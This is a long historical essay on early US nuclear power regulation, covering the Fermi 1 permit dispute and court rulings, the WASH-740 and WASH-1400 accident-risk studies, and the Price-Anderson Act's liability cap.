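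- a demonstration that heating would lower *k* promptly and strongly enough to keep the fuel from melting;
- tests of a new EBR-I core whose fuel rods could not bow;
- "oscillator" experiments, which make small, regular changes in *k* and measure how the power responds;
- mock-ups and design studies to make sure that falling pieces of a melted core could not suddenly form a new critical mass;
- a gradual start-up, with measurements before the reactor reached full power.

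The committee also wanted the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a 15-megawatt breeder planned for Idaho. It said the AEC should turn EBR-II into a true prototype of PRDC's reactor if the other work could not show that the containment would hold. But EBR-II was not due to run until 1959, about when PRDC hoped to start its own plant. The committee found it "impossible to say" whether the answers would arrive in time.

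All the members agreed to the letter, but they differed over how likely the tests were to settle the matter. Brooks put his confidence at about 95 percent and said some colleagues' was as low as 50. Even so, he thought the lack of a prototype was a serious argument against a license. He wrote later that month that new technology always brought surprises, many of which "can be matters of apparently trivial detail". Experiments could answer the questions engineers already knew to ask, but a prototype might also reveal problems they had not anticipated.

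### Who was allowed to read it

Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, gave PRDC a copy of the letter in mid-June. The Joint Committee and the state of Michigan did not get one.

Congress learned of the expert committee's letter through a budget hearing. On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that PRDC would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day, Commissioner Thomas Murray read the letter's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support his request for more research money. He also went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee. Anderson later wrote that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning and issue the permit.

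Anderson demanded the letter. The commissioners feared that their advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their reports, and Price argued that the letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the discussions behind it. On July 13 the AEC sent Anderson a copy but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused.

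By then the applicant, PRDC, had read the advisory letter that the AEC was keeping from Congress and the state. The commissioners learned that autumn that PRDC had a copy. In October they released the letter and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

### The AEC issues the permit

On July 11 PRDC submitted a program of experiments that included many of the committee's tests. Price's staff agreed that nobody could yet promise the reactor would be safe at Lagoona Beach. They thought the company could probably solve the problems before it needed an operating license, and they recommended a conditional permit.

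The commissioners voted on August 1. Murray asked McCullough whether the Safeguards Committee had changed its views since June. McCullough said no, and Murray voted against the permit. Strauss, Willard Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction before it was satisfied about safety, but argued that waiting could delay a very important program and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. The three refused Murray's request that the press release mention the split vote.

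The commissioners may not have overruled their experts. The committee had written about whether PRDC could safely run the reactor, and Brooks told Price that he did not know whether the AEC should let the company build it. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and let the commissioners decide how much risk the program was worth. A week after the vote, McCullough told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to the research they wanted. The decision was the commissioners' to make, but they had tried to keep outsiders from seeing the committee's advice.

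The AEC issued the permit on August 4, four days before the groundbreaking. Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, after the secret English court. He also had a political reason to be angry, because nine days earlier the House had narrowly defeated a bill, backed by Democrats like him, for the government to build power reactors itself.

On the day the AEC issued the permit, Anderson, Congressman Chet Holifield and the Joint Committee's staff director met an official of the AFL-CIO, the national labor federation, to discuss how to respond. Holifield suggested a picket line at the groundbreaking, but the official said that would break labor law. Anderson then urged Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers, to intervene. On August 31, Reuther's union and two others asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing.

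Privately, one union official saw a chance to show that only the government could develop such a reactor. Reuther said publicly that he would support PRDC if the reactor proved safe. Governor Williams accepted that the permit's conditions adequately protected people in Michigan. Politics helps explain why the unions took up the case, but the Safeguards Committee had raised the technical doubts before any union was involved.

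### The hearing

This was the AEC's first contested licensing case. The hearing ran intermittently from January to August 1957, and PRDC kept building because the AEC refused to suspend the permit.

The unions had trouble finding witnesses. Price had warned the AEC's consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws by testifying. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to appear for the unions, so their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, had to make his case by cross-examining members of the Safeguards Committee. Four of them said that research had progressed but that they stood by the letter.

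The physicist Hans Bethe testified for PRDC that oscillator tests at 50 to 100 thermal megawatts could reveal an instability that would not appear until the reactor reached 300. Manson Benedict, one of the committee's more cautious members, agreed that such tests could be useful, but he wanted the AEC to find the cause of EBR-I's instability before anyone tried them on PRDC's reactor.

Halfway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help, along with free use of AEC fuel for up to five years. The two had been negotiating the contract since before the dispute, and the AEC insisted that the contract contained no promise about a license. The Joint Committee declined to authorize the money. That summer, largely because of this case, Congress also amended the law to make licensing more open.

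The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in a final decision in May 1959. They found "reasonable assurance" that PRDC could build and run a reactor of this general type at Lagoona Beach without undue risk to the public, but limited this finding to "the purposes of this provisional construction permit". The unions challenged that qualification in court.

### Must safety be shown before construction?

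Everyone agreed that the AEC had to find the reactor safe before PRDC could run it. The legal question was whether the AEC had to make the same finding, with the same confidence, before PRDC could build it. The 1954 Act did not address this directly. Section 182 required an operating license to provide "adequate protection" for the public. Section 185, on construction permits, set no safety test of its own but treated a permit as a license for most purposes. For a conditional permit, the AEC's regulation required reasonable assurance about "a facility of the general type proposed".

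On June 10, 1960, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the unions. Judge Henry Edgerton held that the AEC had to make the full safety finding at the start, and that Congress had not meant to allow a reactor near so many people without "compelling reasons". The court ordered construction to stop within fifteen days, but PRDC won a stay and kept building. In dissent, Judge Warren Burger argued that the AEC had to be able to proceed step by step with such an uncertain technology. He refused to assume that the agency would call a dangerous reactor safe to rescue the investors.

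The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had planned for separate steps, and that the AEC could leave its definitive finding until the second. Reactors were changing so quickly that engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. Brennan also took Congress's failure to change the procedure as a sign of acceptance, although Anderson had written to the government's lawyer to dispute that argument. He rejected the "compelling reasons" test. The Court did not decide whether Fermi 1 was safe. The AEC would have to do that when PRDC applied to run it.

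Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. Douglas pointed out that the Act explicitly required a safety finding only in its section on license applications. Since a construction permit counted as a license, he concluded that the finding had to come before construction. He also argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be "on the side of the applicant, not on the side of the public."

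The unions had made the same point to the AEC in 1959. The commissioners replied that PRDC was taking the financial risk "with its eyes wide open" and called the idea that this risk would put pressure on them "quite absurd".

### Did the money decide the outcome?

A lot of money was at stake. In 1957 PRDC expected to spend $43.2 million on research, construction and testing, and Time magazine later put the plant's cost at $85 million.

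The AEC let the finished reactor run, but slowly. The first chain reaction came in August 1963, and PRDC tested the reactor at less than one thermal megawatt until late 1965. That December the AEC allowed it to go up to 200 megawatts. This was close to the gradual start-up that the Safeguards Committee had asked for in 1956. But a regulator that was unwilling to refuse a finished plant might also have approved it in this cautious way. Douglas's argument would have been tested only if the experiments had gone badly and the AEC had been forced to decide whether to stop the reactor.

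The signs of momentum are clearer before the plant was finished. The AEC took more than two years to make its first decision on the unions' challenge, while PRDC kept building. By 1961 the government's lawyer was warning that several other companies' construction permits would be illegal if the appeals court was right. The judges were therefore ruling on a practice that had become expensive to undo.

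The accident came on October 5, 1966. In June and August, workers had noticed unusually hot sodium leaving some of the fuel assemblies, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, some readings were nearly 50 percent too high. Touran (2022) writes that the operators suspected a blockage, moved some assemblies to investigate, and restarted the reactor. At about 30 percent of full power, the radiation alarms went off. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, dampers automatically sealed the building's ventilation ducts before the operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted.

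A loose piece of zirconium had blocked 97 percent of the coolant flow to them. It came from a lining that PRDC had added in 1959 to a cone beneath the core, to protect the plant if the coolant flow failed completely and the fuel melted. Engineers later decided that such a complete failure was impossible, so the lining had never been needed. They took out the remaining pieces and installed equipment to detect similar faults. Repairs and tests kept the plant out of service until 1970, and it closed for good in 1972.

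The accident supports Brooks's argument better than Douglas's. The runaway that had most worried the Safeguards Committee did not happen, and the melted fuel did not start a new chain reaction. The cause was the kind of trivial detail Brooks had warned about, a part that PRDC added in 1959. A full safety finding in 1956, which the unions wanted, could not have covered it. The review before operation, on which the Supreme Court relied, dealt with the finished reactor but did not prevent the accident either.

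The money already spent may have had some influence on the operators' decision in the summer of 1966 to keep running a reactor with temperatures they could not explain. But they may have doubted their instruments, or thought they could find the fault only by keeping the reactor running. The prototype that some committee members wanted might have revealed the problem at a remote site, but only if it had the same lining and ran long enough for a piece to break off.

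## How bad did the government think an accident could be?

In July 1956, while Senator Clinton Anderson was trying to get the Safeguards Committee's letter on the PRDC reactor, he also asked the AEC how much damage a runaway reactor could do. Congress was considering a bill under which the government would pay part of the damages from a reactor accident, and nobody could say how large the damages might be. Commissioner Willard Libby had testified on the question in May, but his answers mostly showed how much research the AEC still needed to do.

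Anderson wanted to know how bad an accident could be and what assumptions the answer depended on. The AEC gave the study to Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Kenneth Downes, an engineer and physicist, led the team. Their report, WASH-740, reached the commissioners on March 15, 1957, ten days before hearings on the bill.

### From the reactor to the damage bill

Harold Price and his deputy, Frank Pittman, planned the study as a chain of estimates. The team would first estimate how badly a runaway reaction would damage the reactor, and from that how much radioactive material would escape. They would then track the cloud through the air, work out the doses people received, and add up the cost of contaminated land, water, buildings, crops and animals. Mazuzan and Walker quote the two men's warning that on many crucial points the existing information would "permit us to do little more than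 make intelligent guesses". They had only fragments of evidence on how violent the explosion might be and which elements would escape.

Downes's team imagined a plant of 100 to 200 electric megawatts. The AEC's abstract gives its heat output as 500 megawatts. The plant had a containment and stood near a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city. The site boundary was 2,000 feet from the reactor, whereas Edward Teller's old distance rule would have required about 7 miles of empty land around a plant that size if it had no containment. These were realistic choices in 1957, when PRDC was building a reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The team also assumed that the reactor had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products.

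They then considered three possible releases:

| Assumed release | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fission products leave the core, but none leave the containment | None likely in the best conditions | None likely in the best conditions | Cost of evacuation and of land that people could not use |
| All the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium, reach the open air | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | $0 to $205,000 (doubtful) |
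| Half of all the fission products reach the open air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | $500,000 to about $7 billion |

The upper damage figure for the middle case comes from Mazuzan and Walker. It may be a misprint, since an accident that killed 900 people would surely cost more than $205,000. In the mildest case, people might have to leave even though no radioactive material had escaped, presumably because its radiation would pass through the containment walls.

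For the two larger releases, the team repeated the calculation for dry and rainy days, dry and rainy nights, and two mixtures of particle sizes. With the same amount released, estimated deaths ranged from none to 3,400, depending only on the weather and the particles. The highest estimate of property damage, $7 billion, was more than 150 times the estimated cost of building the Dresden plant.

Much of that damage would have been to land. In the mildest case, only land just outside the plant boundary was affected. In the worst, according to the antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007), the study found that up to 150,000 square miles could be contaminated. That is nearly the size of California and 750 times the area covered by the milk ban after the Windscale fire. Not all of that land would have needed to be evacuated, because land can be safe to walk on and still produce milk or crops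 that are unsafe to consume.

The team generally chose pessimistic values where it lacked knowledge. But it warned that some kinds of weather, combined with other very bad luck, could cause more than $7 billion in damage, and it declined to set an upper limit because it had no way to calculate one.

Reviewers used the term "maximum credible" for accidents in which the containment held. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* applies the term to the accident Brookhaven studied, although Brookhaven's third case assumed that the containment failed.

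### What were the odds?

None of these figures gives the chance of an accident. The team judged the probability of a catastrophe to be "exceedingly low" and looked for a way to put a number on it.

The team first considered operating experience. Reactors had run since 1942 with what the team called a "remarkable safety record", but there were too few of them, and too few resembled power stations, to give reliable statistics. The team also thought that a long run without accidents might make people complacent, and that aging plants might develop faults their designers had not foreseen.

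Another approach was to estimate the chance of each thing that could cause or prevent an accident and combine the results. Most water-cooled reactors tended to limit their own power, for example, and each plant would have a pressure vessel and a containment. But years of radiation might weaken the vessel, and hot metal might react with water violently enough to break the containment. Nobody could assign dependable numbers to these possibilities.

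That left expert opinion. Some of the specialists whom the team approached thought such odds were impossible to calculate, and others feared that a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. A few were willing to guess. Their answers, for one reactor in one year, were:

| Accident | Highest guess | Lowest guess |
|---|---|---|
| Major damage to the core, but no release from the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
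| Significant release from the vessel, but not from the containment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Major release outside the containment | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The experts' guesses differed by a factor of 10 for a release into the containment and by a factor of 10,000 for a release into the open air. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how well the containment would work, and by 1957 the AEC was relying on containment to justify building reactors near cities.

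The team presented the range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion as the experts' "feeling" for the odds and said the numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact", but later writers often quote the range as if it were a finding. Wellock quotes an even stronger admission, that nobody knew the exact odds or ever would. He summarizes the guesses as about one in a million, a figure that reactor experts repeated for years, but this doesn't show how widely the guesses varied.

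Multiplying the worst damage, $7 billion, by the yearly chance of a major release gives an average yearly loss for each reactor. That loss is $70,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000, and $7 if it is 1 in a billion. Both figures somewhat overstate the loss from major releases, because most would happen in better weather and do less damage. An insurer could not set a price from such a wide range. In February 1957 insurance companies provisionally quoted Commonwealth Edison $250,000 a year for Dresden, more than three times the higher figure, to cover a small fraction of $7 billion.

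Insurers would still have had a problem even if they had known the correct average annual loss. A company that collects $7 or $70,000 a year still has to pay $7 billion if the accident happens. Congress therefore needed the damage estimate even without reliable odds.

### Candor or reassurance?

In WASH-740, the AEC told Congress that an accident at a reactor of the size utilities were then ordering might kill 3,400 people, and that the toll could be higher. This was unusually candid for an agency that was trying to start an industry. The Brookhaven team also acknowledged that its results were a "rough approximation".

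The study also estimated the risk to each person, and the result was reassuring. It assumed that 100 reactors were running and used the experts' most pessimistic guess, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident per reactor per year. At that rate, there would be a major accident about every 1,000 years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. In a country of about 170 million people, each person would have roughly a 1 in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for car accidents.

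The arithmetic is right, and using the highest guess was fair. But the team had just said that the guess had no basis in fact, while the risk from cars came from counting deaths. The average also leaves out how the deaths would occur. Three thousand people dying near one city in one week is a different kind of loss from three people dying somewhere in the country each year, and a government might reasonably do more to prevent the concentrated loss.

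Officials focused on the reassuring parts of the report. When the commissioners discussed it on March 20, Libby suggested stressing that the accidents were hypothetical, and chairman Lewis Strauss agreed. At the hearings five days later, Strauss emphasized the experts' belief that the odds of such an accident were very low. He also said that regulation must continue with vigor so that "the conceivable catastrophe shall never happen".

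The frightening figures also helped the AEC, which wanted Congress to pass the liability bill. The prospect of an accident too expensive for any private company to pay for was a strong argument for the bill. Congressman Chet Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose it, used the same worst case to argue that the government was taking on billions of dollars of risk for the industry's benefit. Publishing the figures in 1957 did not go against the AEC's interests, so its response to the next set of figures is better evidence of how candid it was willing to be.

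### The revision that the AEC did not publish

By 1964 utilities were planning much larger reactors, and the Joint Committee asked whether to revise WASH-740. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a booklet on the AEC's later study of reactor risk, describes the exchange. Pittman, who then headed the AEC's reactor research, advised against a revision. He said there was not enough new research to change the method, and that applying the old method to bigger reactors might yield estimates of bigger disasters. A committee member reasoned that the new plants' better containments and safety systems would lead to a more favorable answer, and the AEC went ahead with the revision.

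Pittman was right. A larger reactor holds more fission products, so Brookhaven's new worst case was much worse than the old one:

| | 1957 study | 1965 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The figures for the revision come from the Environment & Society Portal. Better safety systems did not lower them because the calculation assumed those systems had failed. The AEC could not account for the systems without the probability of failure, which Brookhaven had been unable to calculate in 1957.

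The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major accident. The company used the small amount of operating data to estimate that one would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. This was an upper limit, and a few hundred years of combined experience could hardly have supported a much lower one. But with 1,000 reactors running, it allowed for two major accidents a year.

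A second estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the chance of an accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Wellock notes that even at the higher probability, a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

The AEC now had higher damage estimates than in 1957 and no credible estimate of how likely such an accident was. It told the Joint Committee that damage would rise with reactor size, but did not publish the results. Bartel attributes the decision not to publish to both the report's flaws and its likely effect on public opinion. Public opinion was probably the more important reason, because the 1957 study had the same main flaw and the AEC had published it with warnings.

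Opponents of nuclear power knew about the revision and asked the AEC for it. The AEC refused, and in 1970 it also refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, though it promised him an entirely new study. Then Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. The AEC's leaders decided they had no choice, and in 1973 they released the revision, eight years after Brookhaven did the work.

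### Calculating the odds

The new study became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The AEC had started it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Saul Levine of the AEC managed the daily work. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

The AEC's leaders had more than one reason for wanting the study. The Environmental Protection Agency was pressing them to justify leaving the worst accidents out of their environmental reports. Levine hoped that better estimates would help regulators settle technical disputes. But according to notes by Tom Murley, a staff member, the general manager expected the study to "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until he had convincing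 odds.

Rasmussen's team broke each accident into steps. They started with an event such as a broken pipe and asked whether each safety system would then work, which produced a branching diagram called an event tree. They estimated the chance that a system would fail with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the parts and people that could cause it. For example, an emergency cooling system might have two pumps and need only one. If each pump fails once in 100 tries, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 tries.

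The assumption that failures are unrelated is the weak point. If a careless mechanic services both pumps and disables them together once in 1,000 tries, the chance of losing the system is about ten times higher than the simple calculation gives. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fault tree can include one only if somebody has thought of it and can estimate how often it happens.

In May 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen told the commissioners that the chance of a core melting with serious harm to health was about 1 in a million a year. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 a year for each reactor. The two figures describe slightly different events, since a core could melt without much harm to the public. But 1 in 17,000 was still far higher than most experts had expected, and it surprised the draft's own authors. With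 100 reactors, it meant about one core melt every 170 years. The main causes were also unexpected. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the break of a large pipe, the accident that reviewers had concentrated on for years.

The study concluded that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, because much of the radioactive material would settle inside the containment or stay in the ground beneath it. Its executive summary put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year with 100 plants running, and said that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences.

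However, the worst case had hardly changed since 1957. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian antinuclear group CCNR, gives the Rasmussen study's worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness. Brookhaven's 1957 figures were 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries. Rasmussen's reactors were several times larger, so his estimate was lower for their size, and it was far below the 45,000 deaths in the 1965 revision. But the study was reassuring mostly because it put the odds of such an accident so low, and critics concentrated on those odds.

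The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, sponsored its own review of reactor safety, which appeared in Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety* in July 1975. The study group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, found no reason for substantial short-term concern. It thought event trees and fault trees were useful for comparing a plant's strengths and weaknesses, but had no confidence in the probabilities they produced. Using the draft's assumptions about releases, the group also calculated substantially greater long-term harm than the draft had. The executive summary's graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, which left out later cancers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) also challenged the study.

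In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the agency appointed a panel under Lewis to review it. The panel reported in September 1978. It praised the method and recommended wider use of it, but found that the study had:

- relied on a doubtful model of how the weather would spread radioactive material;
- been too optimistic about evacuation;
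- dealt inadequately with earthquakes, fires and human error;
- considered only accidents at full power;
- greatly understated its own uncertainty.

The executive summary had claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five. Brookhaven's experts had differed by a factor of 10,000, and 18 years of work had not produced nearly enough evidence to resolve that disagreement. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against using the study's absolute risk figures uncritically.

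The study's ranking of accidents held up much better than its totals. In March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a major source of risk.

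## Why did Congress cap liability, and what did it get in return?

In March 1957 the AEC told Congress that a reactor accident might do $7 billion of damage. That September the Price-Anderson Act limited the total that victims of an accident could collect to $560 million, unless Congress later voted them more. The act also required reactor owners to buy insurance and backed it with $500 million of public money.

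### A risk that no company could carry

When the government owned every reactor, it bore the cost of any accident. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1954 that private ownership would create a liability problem that "is bigger than any that business has ever had to face". He said the damage from an accident might exceed what a company or its insurer was worth. He wanted companies to buy what insurance they could and the government to cover the rest. Mazuzan and Walker note that he knew this was awkward, since he and the rest of the industry were also asking for more freedom from the government.

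Congress did not address the liability problem in the 1954 Act. It had no research to work from, and the first private reactor was still years away. The Act even required companies that borrowed government fuel to promise not to hold the government responsible for any damage the fuel caused.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there were none for power reactors. Philip Sporn, the president of American Gas and Electric, said in 1956 that insurers needed experience with working reactors, but companies could not get that experience without assurance that somebody would pay for a catastrophe. Congressman Chet Holifield, who wanted the government to build power reactors itself, was less sympathetic. He said in 1955 that companies that had campaigned to enter the business were now "putting their big toe in the water" and finding it cold.

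### What the insurers offered

By March 1955 the AEC had cleared ten insurance executives to study its records and visit its plants. In a preliminary report that June, they described the possible catastrophe as remote but more serious than anything then known in industry. They thought they could probably insure damage to the reactor itself much as they insured boilers. They worried most about injury and damage beyond the plant's boundary.

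The executives also considered it "absolutely necessary" that the AEC keep the Safeguards Committee or a similar body, and that "stringent safety standards" remain a condition of licensing. The AEC already planned to keep the committee, so the report probably did not change its plans. But the report gave the AEC a commercial reason for strict review. If insurers stopped trusting the review, they might withdraw their cover, and companies might give up their reactors.

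In October 1955 the insurers thought they could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. No single company could carry the sums that the industry wanted, so the insurers formed pools, in which many companies each take a small part of the risk. By May 1956 they had organized three:

- a property pool of stock companies, which belong to shareholders;
- a liability pool of stock companies, which together with the property pool could offer about $50 million per plant;
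- a pool of mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, covering both property and liability and hoping to offer $11 million to $15 million.

The total came to about $60 million to $65 million. Insurers had never made more than $15 million available to any other American industry, but $60 million was still less than 1 percent of the AEC's worst-case estimate of $7 billion.

### Who should cover the rest?

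In January 1956 a panel that the Joint Committee had appointed under Robert McKinney, a newspaper publisher, advised against rushing into a federal insurance program. It thought a lack of insurance would not delay any substantial private project for at least two or three years. It called federal insurance "a threat to private atomic enterprise, not a benefit", to be considered only as a last resort. The panel was right that there was time, since Dresden did not start up until the autumn of 1959, but companies had to decide much sooner whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on plants they might be unable to insure.

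The AEC's staff also thought it was too early to act. They treated insurance mainly as a question of what it would take to get reactors built, and advised the commissioners to base their decision on whether the industry would go ahead without government cover. They did not expect new technical information about the danger to affect that decision.

Officials and legislators considered several arrangements:

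- **Excess insurance or reinsurance.** The government could sell insurance above the private limit, or stand behind private insurers that sold it. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed legislation for the president, favored reinsurance. The insurers objected to a government role in their business.
- **Indemnity.** The government could promise to pay any claims above the private insurance. The AEC proposed this with no upper limit, because its staff thought that any figure would be arbitrary and might leave victims short.
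- **A cap on liability.** A bill from Congressman Sterling Cole would have limited total liability to twice the original cost of the plant. For Dresden, at its estimated cost of $45 million, that would have been $90 million. Some lawyers doubted that this was constitutional.

In March 1956 Arthur Murphy, a New York lawyer, wrote a report for the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. He argued that the AEC's responsibility for public health and safety should include making sure that accident victims received compensation. Mazuzan and Walker think the report helped make protecting the public as important in the debate as protecting companies. Most participants at a closed Joint Committee seminar later that month agreed that Congress should act.

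Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, combined an indemnity with a cap. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, came up with the figure of $500 million. He had no hard evidence for a realistic amount, so he chose the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson accepted the figure because he doubted that Congress would pass a bill that amounted to "a blank check".

The AEC then unintentionally helped Anderson. In May, Commissioner Willard Libby testified that the worst accident at a reactor of 100 thermal megawatts would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. Anderson asked why $560 million would not be enough. In June the AEC sent the committee a new estimate of up to $900 million in damage from an accident at a plant of Dresden's size. The committee kept the $500 million figure anyway, and Congress left it in the law it passed after the AEC published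 the $7 billion estimate.

The insurance bill failed in 1956 because Democrats had tied it to their bill for government-built reactors. When the House rejected the reactor bill by 203 votes to 191, Democrats refused to bring up the insurance bill. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, the House passed a new version on July 1, 1957, and the Senate followed on August 16, with little controversy. It became law on September 2.

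### How the Act divided the cost

*Public Law 85-256* (1957) has two stated purposes, to protect the public and to encourage the nuclear industry. The owner of a plant of at least 100 electric megawatts had to carry as much private liability insurance as the market would sell. The owner also had to sign an agreement under which the Atomic Energy Commission would pay claims above that amount, up to $500 million per accident. The Act limited the total liability of everyone involved to the private insurance plus the $500 million.

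The agreement covered the plant's owner and anyone else who might be liable, such as the designer or the maker of a faulty valve, so victims did not have to find out whether the company at fault could afford to pay. They still had to show that somebody was legally liable.

If claims seemed likely to exceed the limit, the AEC or any of the companies could ask a federal district court to halt payments, divide the fund among the victims and set some of it aside for injuries that appeared later. Otherwise, the first people to win their lawsuits might have emptied the fund before others knew they were ill.

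With $60 million of private insurance, the arrangement worked out like this:

| Total claims | Private insurers pay | Government pays | Unpaid | Share victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | 100 percent |
| $560 million | $60 million | $500 million | Nothing | 100 percent |
| $1 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $440 million | 56 percent |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $6.44 billion | 8 percent |

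If a court had divided the fund in proportion to loss, a family that lost a $20,000 house in the $7 billion accident would have received $1,600. It would probably have received less, because the limit included the cost of investigating claims and defending lawsuits, and the $7 billion counted only property damage. The 43,000 injured people and the families of the 3,400 dead would have been claiming from the same fund. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but victims had no right to it.

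### Did companies need the protection?

At the Joint Committee's seminar in March 1956, some utilities said they would not begin construction without protection. Hudson Searing of Consolidated Edison had said a year earlier that his company was large enough to go ahead. He now said it would build its reactor but would not load fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem.

Companies had an obvious interest in saying this, but they acted less cautiously. Consolidated Edison, Commonwealth Edison and PRDC had all applied for permits before the seminar, and PRDC broke ground within two weeks of the first bill failing. So the most important private projects were under way before the law existed, though their owners had good reason to expect that Congress would eventually help.

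Searing's threat not to load the fuel is easier to believe. Building a reactor put only the company's investment at risk, but running it could expose the company to claims larger than all its assets. The Act passed before any of these large plants was ready for fuel, so nobody found out whether the owners would have left them idle. Probably some would have, or smaller companies would have stayed out.

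Besides a private industry, Congress got a guaranteed source of compensation for accident victims. PRDC existed to build and own one reactor, so an accident could have destroyed most of the assets from which victims might have collected. Under the Act, victims could at least count on the insurance and the indemnity. Anderson also used the bill to get licensing changes that the AEC had resisted, including compulsory public hearings.

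### Subsidy and safety

Reactor owners paid the government up to $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of heat output. Dresden's fee, at 630 thermal megawatts, was at most $18,900 a year for $500 million of cover, and the AEC could charge demonstration plants less. The private insurers' provisional quote for Dresden was $250,000. If that was for the full $60 million, private cover cost about 110 times as much per dollar as the government's. Some of the difference was reasonable, because private insurance alone would cover small accidents.

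The cap on liability was the larger subsidy. At the most pessimistic odds in the AEC's study, the $7 billion accident would cause an average loss of $70,000 per reactor per year. Private insurers would bear $600 of that, the government $5,000 and the victims $64,400. The fee the government charged might have more than covered its share. The victims would bear 92 percent of the loss from that accident whatever its true odds.

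Holifield argued in 1956 that the bill would let private industry take undue risks with public safety. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not provide full coverage. Their refusal was weaker evidence of danger than he suggested, because an insurer might reasonably refuse to cover even a very unlikely loss if it would bankrupt the company.

His point about incentives was stronger. The Act's fund did not pay for the damaged plant itself, so an owner still had a strong financial reason to avoid melting the core. But the owner had much less financial reason to pay for a stronger containment or a more remote site, which could protect the public if the core did melt. The private insurers would lose $60 million whether the public's losses were $60 million or $7 billion. Damage beyond $560 million cost the companies and the government nothing under the Act. Fear of lawsuits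 could therefore do little to prevent the worst accidents, and the public depended more heavily on the AEC's review.

*How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, criticizes the fixed fund because each victim's payment shrinks as the number of victims grows. Someone injured by an accident near a city would probably receive less than someone with the same injury from an accident in a thinly populated area. The article also argues that the Act encouraged companies to build near cities. They already wanted to do so to save on power lines, and the cap removed one reason not to.

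The Carolina Environmental Study Group challenged the cap, and in 1977 a federal district court ruled it unconstitutional. The court found that the amount had no rational relation to the possible losses, that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, and that victims lost their right to sue without getting enough in return. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Court that the assured fund, easier claims and Congress's commitment to consider further help were a reasonable substitute for ordinary lawsuits.

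That reasoning is persuasive for a company like PRDC, which could not have paid much anyway, but less so for equipment makers such as General Electric, which had other businesses and assets that victims might have collected from without the cap.

### From taxpayers to reactor owners

The government's promise originally applied to plants licensed before August 1967. By then, reactors were expected to have enough of a record to get ordinary insurance. Congress has repeatedly extended the program and changed who pays. Brown (2021) describes the main steps in *Legislative History Of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act*, a history written for a group of energy contractors.

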